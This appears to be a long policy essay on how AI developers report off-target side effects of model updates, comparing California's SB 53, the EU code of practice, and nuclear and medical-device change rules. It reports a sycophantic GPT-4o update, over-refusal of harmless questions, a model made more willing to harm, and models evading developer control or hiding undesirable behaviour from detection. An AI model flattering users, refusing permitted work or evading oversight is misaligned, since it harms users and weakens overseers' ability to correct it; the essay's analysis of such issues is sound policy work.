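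Wiener would leave out the last type. He compares it to hospital triage, which is needed because resources are scarce, whereas a treatment can have side effects even if it is free and unlimited. He worries that analysts who convert costs into deaths will think they have dealt with side effects when they haven't. Rascoff and Revesz reply that the four types belong together because they differ mainly in how directly the rule leads to the harm.

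Rascoff and Revesz mainly object that scholars, judges and White House reviewers looked for the harmful side effects of rules and hardly ever for the beneficial ones. Such ancillary benefits are easy to find. For example, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, meant to reduce air pollution, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Counting a rule's unexpected harms but not its unexpected benefits makes the rule look worse than it is. Rascoff and Revesz trace this habit to the 1980s and 1990s, when politicians who wanted less regulation promoted this kind of analysis.

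They also give an example of how the search for side effects can be lopsided. Manufacturers withdrew thalidomide in 1961 because it caused birth defects. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, and doctors have since used it to treat other skin disorders. Drug approval strongly emphasizes finding and reporting adverse effects but has no comparable system for finding beneficial ones, so it isn't surprising that the harms came to light decades earlier.

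#### Graham and Wiener's defense

Graham and Wiener mentioned beneficial side effects in their book, but expected them to be less common than harmful ones. They reasoned that an organized group will often press a regulator to reduce a risk to its own members, and that the regulator may do so by shifting the risk onto people outside the group. They saw no comparable pressure that would produce unexpected benefits for outsiders. A regulator who noticed such a benefit would probably seek political support in return for it, or trim the rule to avoid providing it without getting anything in return.

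Rascoff and Revesz find several weaknesses in this argument. It covers only side effects that fall on a different group of people, whereas many fall on the same people the rule protects. Industry and public-interest groups usually fight over a rule, so opponents have a chance to point out its dangers. A group that wants a rule also has reason to favor a version that benefits others, because that version will meet less resistance. And regulators often can't remove a side benefit, or would gain nothing from the effort.

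The reply seems right about regulators' incentives, though neither side counted how often each kind of side effect occurs. The count may not matter much anyway. Even if ancillary benefits were rare, leaving one out would give the wrong answer for the rule that had it. Wiener wrote in 2020 that the 1995 book had asked for a full analysis of both harms and "co-benefits". That may be so, but his formula from 1998 has no separate term for them. Equal treatment would add one:

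ΔTR + ancillary benefits − ΔCR

Rascoff and Revesz want agencies to do this themselves from the start, because they don't expect White House reviewers or courts to correct the imbalance. Their example is limits on sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Power plants can comply by switching from coal to natural gas, which releases about 45% less carbon dioxide for the same energy, so the limits also slow global warming. But natural gas can leak methane, another greenhouse gas, as Wiener had pointed out elsewhere, so an even-handed analyst would have to count that too.

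### Circular A-4

A year later, equal treatment became official guidance in the United States. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major federal rules for the president, tells agencies how to analyze them in Circular A-4. In the September 2003 version's section on ancillary impacts, OMB directs agencies to look beyond a rule's direct effects for important ancillary benefits and countervailing risks, and to apply the same standards of evidence to both. One example is fuel economy standards for light trucks, which might reduce pollution from refineries but make the trucks less safe. Agencies needn't formally analyze minor or highly speculative effects, and should concentrate on those that could change which option ranks best. This is close to Wiener's advice about deliberation costs. Graham, one of the targets of the earlier criticism, was running OMB's regulatory review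 office by then and oversaw the guidance that addressed it.

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. Agencies still had to compare the benefits and costs of each option with a baseline, for repeals as well as new rules, and to discuss important effects that they couldn't put a price on. The disputed changes mostly concerned how much weight to give various effects. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the final text set a default discount rate of 2% and recommended ways to count effects outside the country and to give more weight to gains and losses for poorer people. A discount rate reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. At 2%, a benefit of $100 million in 50 years is worth about $37 million today. At the 2003 version's rates of 3% and 7%, it is worth about $23 million and $3 million.

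How much weight regulators give to future harm, and whether they count harm abroad, can decide whether an ancillary benefit matters at all. For example, a rule limiting sulfur may also prevent carbon dioxide emissions, which would have done their damage mostly in the future and largely abroad. Two agencies could agree on how many tons the rule prevents and still differ more than tenfold on the value of preventing them.

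E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* describes the revision as giving greater weight to the benefits of rules and supporting President Biden's climate policy. Conservatives had long opposed it, and in January 2025 an executive order directed OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, 2025). Susan Dudley, a former head of OMB's regulatory review office, said that revoking it was "the right thing to do". According to OMB's *Regulatory Matters*, the new text had applied to most final rules only since January 1 of that year. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argued that going back to the old text without public comment or peer review might leave later rules open to legal challenge. In February 2026, Cordes (2026), an economist who had reviewed the draft revision for OMB, still described the revision as rescinded,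 which leaves the 2003 version in force.

Regulators are again instructed to count side effects of both kinds, and the dollar values assigned to those effects have changed twice in just over a year. Anyone who recorded only a net dollar figure in 2024 would have to redo the analysis, whereas a record of tons, injuries and illnesses would still be usable.

### What courts have required

Judges once gave agencies considerable freedom to ignore side effects. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was stopping the sale of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin in 1975, their maker objected that farmers would switch to another pesticide with the same cancer risk. The court answered that no law required the agency to address every hazard at once.

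In 1991 a different court took a stricter view in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, where an industry group challenged a rule meant to reduce exposure to asbestos. The judges struck the rule down, partly because the EPA had not considered that the likely substitutes for asbestos could also cause cancer. Road safety was also an issue, since asbestos made very good brake linings and a worse material might lead to more crashes.

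*American Trucking v. EPA* (1999) concerned ground-level ozone, which damages people's lungs but also screens out some ultraviolet light, so reducing it might cause more skin cancer and cataracts. The EPA said the law allowed it to consider only what ozone does as a pollutant. Judge Stephen Williams thought it "bizarre" that a law meant to improve health would "lock the agency into looking at only one half" of a substance's effects on health. The court told the EPA to consider ozone's health benefits too. In November 2001 the agency proposed to keep its standard, concluding that the extra harm from ultraviolet light was negligible compared with the benefit to people's lungs. Two economists objected that the agency had not given the scientific evidence enough weight.

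In the ozone case, the court required the agency to consider side effects, and the agency did so and proposed the same standard. How thoroughly an agency must consider them is less clear. In 1992, a court faulted the highway safety agency for neglecting the risk that fuel economy standards would put people in smaller, more dangerous cars, but the dissenting judge thought the agency had already considered that risk sufficiently.

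Rascoff and Revesz argue that lawsuits tilt the analysis toward harmful side effects. When a court strikes down a rule, the older, usually weaker one normally stays in force while the agency reconsiders. A company that wants less regulation therefore gains from winning. An environmental group that sues for a stricter rule may win and still end up with a weaker one for years, so it has less reason to sue. Judges seldom hear complaints that an agency overlooked a beneficial side effect. Industry brought both the asbestos and ozone cases, and in each the neglected side effect counted against the rule.

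### What carries over to AI developers

An agency has to forecast how millions of people will respond to a rule before it exists, and then justify its decision. A developer under a disclosure duty would compare two versions of its own product and report the differences. Measuring is easier than forecasting, but the developer has a commercial interest in the result.

Direct side effects apply most readily to AI updates, because a developer can give the old and new models the same harmless questions and count the refusals. Substitution and lulling effects depend on how users respond, so testing a model won't reveal them. If a chatbot stops answering questions about drug doses, some users will ask a pharmacist and others will turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. If a developer advertises a new safeguard, users may stop checking the answers. A duty to report changes in a model's behavior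 would miss both effects, so somebody would have to study users as well. The health effects of a developer's compliance costs are too remote to belong in a report on those changes.

Wiener's formula works poorly for AI updates. Airbag deaths and rescues can both be counted in lives, but a refused question about chemistry and an answered question about nerve gas have no common unit. In the *OPIUM* experiment, a safety adjustment cut both compliance with harmful requests and full answers to harmless ones by about 18 percentage points. Subtracting one from the other gives roughly zero, which hides both changes. A developer should report the two changes separately, as regulators eventually did for drivers and children.

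The frontier still helps in interpreting such results. When the researchers modified their adjustment, the model answered more harmless requests but also complied with more harmful ones. The modified version looked like a move along the frontier when compared with the first adjustment, but it did better than the original model on both measures. The same update can look like a trade-off or a pure improvement depending on the baseline, so a developer free to choose the baseline could pick the one that makes the update look better.

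Harms and benefits should also get equal treatment in disclosures about AI updates, although the likely bias is the opposite of the one Rascoff and Revesz worried about, which was reviewers dwelling on the harms of regulation. A company announcing a new model prefers to talk about what got better, as OpenAI did in release notes that listed improvements and no limitations. Requiring the same evidence for harms and benefits would limit this bias. It would also protect safety interventions from a one-sided list of their drawbacks, which matters if, as some fear, disclosure would discourage safety work.

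Model updates also require balancing the effort of looking for side effects against the harm from missing them, but a developer can't be left to strike that balance alone. By Wiener's reasoning, the developer should do the looking, since it has both versions and can test them more cheaply than anyone else. However, much of the harm from a missed side effect falls on users and downstream developers, so a company that minimized only its own costs would stop looking too early. This is probably the best argument for a legal duty rather than trusting each company's judgment.

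Wiener warned that rules from separate agencies could interact, as drugs from separate doctors do. AI companies face a similar problem when they update their models. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Reporting on each change separately would not have revealed their combined effect, so the disclosure requirement has to cover the complete update.

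In his 2020 essay, Wiener also asks regulators to keep monitoring a rule's intended and unintended effects after they adopt it, and to revise the rule if the harm is serious. Developers are better placed than agencies to do this. The EPA took about two years to propose an answer to the court's question about ozone, while OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic model within days.

The court cases are the least applicable to AI updates. A judge could order the EPA to consider ultraviolet light because Congress had told the agency to weigh all of a pollutant's identifiable effects on health, and because the challengers could point to research on ozone. An AI developer has no such instruction unless a legislature writes one. Outsiders would also need to know that an update had happened and roughly what it changed to identify anything the developer had overlooked. In April 2025, ChatGPT's users had a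 release note that referred vaguely to "subtle changes".

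## What AI rules now require when a model is updated

California and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced AI models to report on some of their updates. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to prevent disasters, such as someone using a chatbot to make a biological weapon, and most off-target changes don't pose that kind of risk. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, made the model sycophantic, but there is no sign that it made the model more useful to a terrorist. Under today's rules, a developer that noticed such a change before release would probably not have to disclose it in California, though in Europe it might have to tell a regulator.

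### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers frontier developers (companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) and has extra requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill by simplifying the disclosures, requiring a less stringent report from smaller companies, and merging a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk".

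California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give the developer's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The developer can provide this information in a system card.

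Anthropic publishes similar facts in its Transparency Hub. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives a release date of September 2026, describes the model's inputs and outputs, and refers readers to a usage policy. Facts like these would not change if a model became sycophantic.

Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of any outside evaluators. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI (2025) reproduces in its safety framework, is narrow. The model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

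- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Suppose an update made a chatbot agree with patients who wanted to stop taking their medication, and 60 of them became seriously ill. The developer would not have to mention the change in its risk summary. There would be more than 50 injuries, but they would not come from a single incident, and agreeing with a patient isn't on the list.

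SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A developer could therefore mislead the public about how an update changed a model's flattery or accuracy without violating SB 53. Developers can also redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

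An early dispute over the law also concerned dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

California has a second disclosure law that applies to more updates. According to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, developers must post documentation about their training data when they release a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" to one. Section 3110 of the state's Civil Code defines that as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. That would probably cover an update that made a model sycophantic or much worse at chemistry. But the developer only has to describe the training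 data. xAI's disclosure lists broad sources, such as public web pages and users' data, and the month when training began for each of eight Grok models. It doesn't describe how any model's behavior differs from that of the previous one.

### How developers define a substantial modification

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must describe in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't have to explain how they decide. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a legal guide, advises companies to define the term in their internal policy and suggests that the definition might cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes.

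Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest test among the main developers for when a later version of a model counts as substantially modified. A version qualifies if it has either meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. After each round of further training, Google compares versions on features such as size and general benchmark scores, and may run quick versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

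Google compares a new model version with the last one that had a full assessment of dangerous capabilities, which isn't necessarily the one just before it. Several small increases in capability can therefore add up to a substantial modification. This avoids the gradual, unrecorded drift that could affect the medical chatbot in the first section.

However, Google's test counts only increases in capability. An update that made that chatbot stop referring most emergencies would not count as a substantial modification, and neither would one that made a model more sycophantic or made it refuse harmless questions more often. A new system prompt or filter might not lead to a comparison at all, since Google makes these comparisons after further training.

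A capability test makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but even there it can miss changes in what a model tends to do. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it became more willing to do harm without necessarily becoming more capable. Google considers a model's tendencies when deciding whether some misalignment risks are acceptable, but it decides whether a later version needs a new assessment based only on increases in capability.

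OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, doesn't define a substantial modification. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reason to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI makes no similar promise for models covered only by California's law. OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the report needs updating. Regulators might accept this as the explanation SB 53 requires, but readers can't tell from it which updates would lead to a new report.

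xAI has not defined the term in either version of its framework. The first, from December 2025, did set a numerical limit on dishonesty. A model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. An update could have raised the rate from 10% to 49% without breaching that limit. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) dropped the figure and wrote that it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. Both versions treat sycophancy as a behavior that could make loss of control more likely, so xAI might at least test for a change like GPT-4o's. Neither version commits it to publishing the result.

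Other developers also focus their frameworks on extreme risks. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic outcomes in three similar areas. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves less capable models to the company's broader AI governance program. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law that would require developers to update a system card after substantially modifying a model, but its summary of the proposal doesn't define substantial modification either.

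Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that companies' frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and truly independent audits. For updates, the bigger problem is that companies choose which changes trigger a public report, so two developers could make the same change to similar models and only one might have to report it.

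### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can meet these obligations by signing the European Commission's voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to write a Model Report for each such model and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

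#### When a developer must update its report

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks. One example the code gives is a material change in the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances", for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when the model answers. (Affordances are what a model's setup allows it to do, such as browse the web.) If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

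This is much stricter than California's rule. It covers propensities, such as sycophancy, as well as capabilities, and it covers changes in either direction. However, a change in propensities is only an example of a reason to doubt the earlier risk assessment. If an update makes a model flatter its users more without increasing systemic risk, the developer doesn't have to revise its report before releasing the update.

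It's debatable whether sycophancy could count as a systemic risk. The main risks listed in the code are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and signatories must also look for others. Following the code, xAI noted in its 2026 framework that harm could affect public health or society as a whole. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users encourages even a small share of them to stop their medication, it arguably threatens public health. But OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of human behavior, with influence operations and election interference as examples. A model that tells people what they want to hear doesn't fit that description well.

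The trigger also depends on what the developer already knows. OpenAI had not tested its April 2025 update for sycophancy, so it might reasonably have said it had no grounds to update a report. The code also requires lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life, but developers choose those points, and the tests only have to cover systemic risks.

Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk they have identified. A model that had become much worse at answering ordinary medical questions could still qualify as similarly safe, because the comparison covers only systemic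 risk.

OpenAI's version of the first exception is broader than the code's. OpenAI says it will not consider an update necessary if the model's *capabilities* have not materially changed, and it leaves out propensities and affordances. Read literally, this wording would let OpenAI skip the six-month update for a model that had become more sycophantic but no more capable. The AI Office might not accept that reading.

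#### What the report contains

The Model Report covers behavior in far more detail than California's transparency report. Under Measure 7.1, it must describe the model's propensities, the versions on the market, and how those versions differ in their systemic risks and safeguards. It must also include the system prompt and a description of how the developer intends the model to behave, such as which topics it should refuse. This gives the AI Office a standard for judging whether a behavior is intended. But the report doesn't record each update's purpose, so the office could not always tell an off-target change from a target effect.

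The code covers side effects that make a model harder to supervise. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to describe the limitations of its safety measures, and the code's example is that training on undesirable behavior makes future cases harder to detect. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning had much the same effect. A signatory that found such a problem in a released model would have good reason to include it in the report. Measure 7.5 also mentions reasoning that has become harder for people to read.

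It does less to address side effects that make a model less useful. Recital (f) encourages developers to reduce risks "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", for example by guarding against biological weapons without unduly limiting useful biomedical work. The drafters clearly had over-refusal in mind, but a recital explains a text's aims and imposes no duty. The measures on Model Reports don't require a developer to say how many harmless biology questions its model has stopped answering.

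An updated report must come with a changelog that gives a version number and date and records how and why the report itself has changed. A disclosure duty would instead require a record of how the model's behavior has changed. If a developer decided that a model update did not affect systemic risk, and so left its report unchanged, it would have nothing to log.

#### Who sees it

Signatories send the AI Office the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. They send any update within five business days of approving it internally. If the office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can take up to 15 business days longer, provided it sends an interim report without delay. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. They publish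 nothing for a model that is similarly safe or safer.

Article 53 of the AI Act gives downstream developers a separate right to up-to-date documentation. Developers of general-purpose models, whether or not the models pose systemic risk, must maintain it so that companies building on them can understand their capabilities and limitations. Of the European rules, this comes closest to covering ordinary side effects. A start-up whose mental-health assistant began to echo patients' wishes after an update could argue that its supplier's documentation was out of date. But the Act's list of minimum contents mostly covers items such as intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats and training data. It doesn't mention changes in behavior between versions, so a supplier could cover the whole list and still leave the start-up to discover the problem itself.

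#### After someone is hurt

The code also requires signatories to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, even when there is no catastrophic risk. A signatory must report the incident within 15 days of learning, or suspecting with reasonable likelihood, that its model's involvement led to the harm, or within 10 days if someone died. The first report covers the harm and the chain of events, and a later one must include a root cause analysis. If a user had become seriously ill after a sycophantic model praised them for stopping their medication, and the developer had found out, it would have had to report the case and eventually explain the update's role in it.

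This duty can reveal an off-target change only after someone has suffered serious harm and the developer has connected that harm to the model. It would not cover a model that gave millions of people slightly worse advice.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by evaluating the models, restricting their access to the market, and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). With access to two versions of a model, the Commission could in principle look for side effects that the developer had missed, but it would still need a rule that made them reportable.

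### Other rules in the United States

New York's RAISE Act will probably add little on off-target changes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Her office described it as building on California's framework. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the law is still about severe harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. That may help explain the gap, because developers had no common practice of reporting off-target changes for lawmakers to copy.

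The federal government's purchasing rules cover the ordinary quality of a model's answers. A July 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Truthfulness includes answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. In December 2025, OMB told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as system cards and for a way to report answers that violate the principles. An update that made a model less accurate could therefore put a vendor in breach of contract, even if it posed no danger. The contract determines whether the vendor has to announce the decline, and other customers may never hear of it.

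The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. If a company advertised an update as making its model more honest when its own tests showed the opposite, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. Silence about a change is harder to challenge. In a 1984 case, the FTC decided that the tractor maker International Harvester had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers properly that hot fuel could spray out of the tank. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. This test could cover an undisclosed change that led to serious medical harm, but probably not a loss of writing quality.

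In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. An investigation like this can uncover off-target changes long after they happened, but it doesn't require developers to report them routinely.

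The newest federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and AI companies signed it on September 29, 2026. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*) On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of these steps requires a report when a model is updated, though the standards could still require companies to track side effects.

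The table compares these rules by how they would treat an off-target change that poses no catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" frontier model | Basic facts; for large developers, catastrophic risk summaries | Public | Developers set the threshold; ordinary behavior left out |
| California's training-data law | Material change in functionality or performance | Description of training data | Public | Nothing on behavior |
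| EU code, Model Report | Reason to doubt that systemic risks are still acceptable; six-month updates for top models | Propensities, intended behavior, safeguards and their limits | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Side effects unrelated to systemic risk |
| EU code, serious incidents | Death or other serious harm linked to the model | Harm, chain of events, root cause | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Only after serious harm |
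| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation out of date | Capabilities and limitations | Downstream developers | No explicit comparison of versions |
| New York's RAISE Act (planned for 2027) | Safety incident | Incident report; published safety protocols | State; public | Focus on severe harm |
| US procurement guidance | Federal purchase of a language model | System cards and similar documents | Purchasing agency | Notice of updates depends on the contract |
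| FTC powers | Suspected deception or unfairness | Whatever investigators demand | FTC | No routine reporting |
| White House accord | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | Safety teams, auditors, control standards | No report on updates | Voluntary; side effects not mentioned |

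## Deciding which updates must be reported

California's SB 53 and the EU code leave developers considerable freedom to decide which updates need a new report. A duty to disclose off-target changes would need a clearer trigger, or rule for when a developer must assess or report an update. Lawmakers could define the trigger by type of change, for example by covering all retraining, or by measured effect, so that a developer must report an update if a test score moves by more than a set amount. They could also require reports on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whatever has changed. Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and banks have tried all three approaches, usually in combination.

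### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a nuclear plant based on a long safety report that describes its design and the accidents it should withstand. Operators constantly make changes, such as installing a new valve, and the NRC could not review them all. Since 1962, a rule called 10 CFR 50.59 has let operators make many changes without prior approval.

An operator begins by screening each proposed change. It checks whether the change affects a job that the equipment has to do, the way the equipment does it, or the analysis showing that it will work. If so, the operator usually has to write an evaluation. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, it needs the NRC's approval before making any change that would:

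- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident covered in the safety report
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the methods of analysis on which the safety report relied

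A change to the technical specifications in the license also needs approval. The operator can make other changes without approval, but it must keep a written explanation of why each one didn't need it. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of these changes and a summary of each evaluation.

This arrangement saves the NRC a great deal of work. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) estimates that operators screen about 475 changes per reactor each year and fully evaluate about five, so nearly all changes are decided at the screening stage. NRC guidance suggests that inspectors review 12 to 25 screenings and 6 to 12 evaluations every three years. A single reactor produces about 1,400 screenings in that time.

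The words "more than a minimal increase" date from 1999. The nuclear industry had complained that the older wording meant even trivial changes went to the NRC, and that operators had dropped some useful changes to avoid the approval process. Under the looser wording, a series of minimal increases could in principle add up, because each change becomes part of the safety report against which the operator judges the next one. Google's choice of baseline for its AI models guards against this kind of accumulation.

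#### The San Onofre steam generators

The best-known failure under this rule happened at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in southern California. Each of its two working reactors had two steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor flowed through thousands of narrow tubes and boiled the water around them. By the early 2000s the tubes were deteriorating, and the plant's operator, Southern California Edison, hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build replacement generators.

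The new generators were the same height as the old ones but 23.6 tons heavier. Their tubes were made of an alloy that resists corrosion better but conducts heat less well, so Mitsubishi needed more tube surface to produce the same power. It increased the number of tubes from 9,350 to 9,727, packed them more tightly, and removed a central support.

Edison told the NRC in 2006 that it would replace the generators under 10 CFR 50.59. It concluded that it needed approval only for some related changes to its technical specifications. This was common, since 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced them under the same rule since 1989. In 2009, NRC inspectors checked Edison's screening and evaluation for the first reactor as one of 35 items and found no problem.

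On January 31, 2012, less than a year after the second reactor restarted with its new generators, a tube in one of them leaked. The leak exposed the public to a negligible amount of radiation, but eight tubes then failed pressure tests, and Edison found that more than 100 had been rubbing against each other. It never restarted either reactor, and in June 2013 it announced that it would retire both.

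NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012) traces the wear to a faulty computer model. A tube starts to vibrate violently when steam and water flow past it above a critical speed. Designers divide the expected flow speed by this critical speed, and the ratio must stay below 1. Mitsubishi's calculations never gave more than 0.5, which looked like a comfortable margin. But other companies' software and the inspectors' own model gave much higher flow speeds, some of them three to four times Mitsubishi's. Tripling the speed would by itself raise a ratio of 0.5 to 1.5.

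The NRC's reviewers disagreed about whether Edison had followed the rule. In 2012, inspectors found that Edison had "appropriately reviewed" the major design changes, but they left open a question about its switch to different analysis software. In a follow-up inspection, they decided that the switch had not needed approval, though Edison had given the wrong reason for thinking so. In 2014, the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that inspectors had missed weaknesses in Edison's paperwork in 2009 and that the NRC still could not rule out that Edison had needed approval. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told investigators that Edison should have asked for approval, and that the NRC would not have approved the design.

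The next year, three senior NRC officials answered the criticism in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), concluding that the rule was still adequate. Nobody had recognized the design flaw, so Edison could not have considered it in its evaluation. In their view, 10 CFR 50.59 only determines who must approve a change, and operators are supposed to verify the design first under separate rules, which the NRC found Edison had violated. The officials planned better training for inspectors and clearer guidance for operators, partly because at least 14 methods of analysis had reportedly changed without appearing in Edison's screening.

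Their reading of the rule seems right, but it shows the weakness of any trigger that relies on a company's own analysis. Edison would have had to seek approval if the new generators made a malfunction noticeably more likely. It believed they did not, because the danger did not show up in the faulty model's results. It's uncertain whether an NRC review would have helped. Reviewers who relied on Mitsubishi's numbers would probably have missed the flaw too, but the inspectors found the fast flow when they ran their own model. The NRC has kept this approach. Its newer Part 53 rules also let operators make some changes without prior approval, as eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* shows.

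An AI developer could easily make Edison's mistake. OpenAI did not test its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for sycophancy, so it could have screened its test results honestly and found no change in sycophancy to report.

The criterion about methods of analysis would be worth copying. If a developer changes its test questions or its automated grader at the same time as its model, it can no longer tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the model. A disclosure duty could require a report in such cases, unless the developer also runs the old model on the new tests.

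### Medical devices

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k), an application showing that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. When the maker later changes the device, it must decide whether to file another. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this test to software.

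The FDA's test applies whether or not the maker intended a change to have a significant effect. According to a summary of the 2016 draft of that guidance by the law firm AGG (2016), a change intended to make a device significantly safer or more effective will probably need a new application. If the change has no such aim, the maker still needs to assess whether it could have a significant effect, and should consider unintended consequences. The name of the change doesn't matter either, since a "bug fix, hot patch, software change or tweak" is a design change under FDA rules (Arnold & Porter, 2016).

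According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the draft didn't require a new application for most security patches that affect nothing else, or for most changes that only return a device to the version the FDA last cleared. A maker would probably have to file if the change could create a hazardous situation, require a new safety control, or affect how the device works clinically. DiMe, a digital medicine society, points out that makers must document every change, even if they don't have to file.

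These rules would suit AI updates in two ways. They cover lost effectiveness as well as new dangers, so they would apply to a chatbot that had stopped answering ordinary medical questions. They also apply to safety improvements, so a developer could not treat a new filter as having only benefits.

The FDA also found that a low threshold can provoke strong resistance. In 2011 it issued new guidance on when a changed device needs another application. Manufacturers claimed that the guidance would increase applications exponentially, and in 2012 Congress made the FDA withdraw it, which Sidley (2017), another law firm, calls an "extraordinary move". Nobody found out whether the manufacturers were right. Reporting an update to an AI model would cost less than applying for clearance, but developers could raise the same objection if they had to report every trivial edit.

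The word "could" is also hard to apply to language models. An engineer can often rule out effects from a change to an insulin pump's display, but this is much harder after retraining a chatbot, even on data that looks ordinary. Taken literally, the FDA's test would cover nearly all retraining. Under a looser reading, developers would have to predict which side effects are likely, which even experts do badly.

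#### Change plans approved in advance

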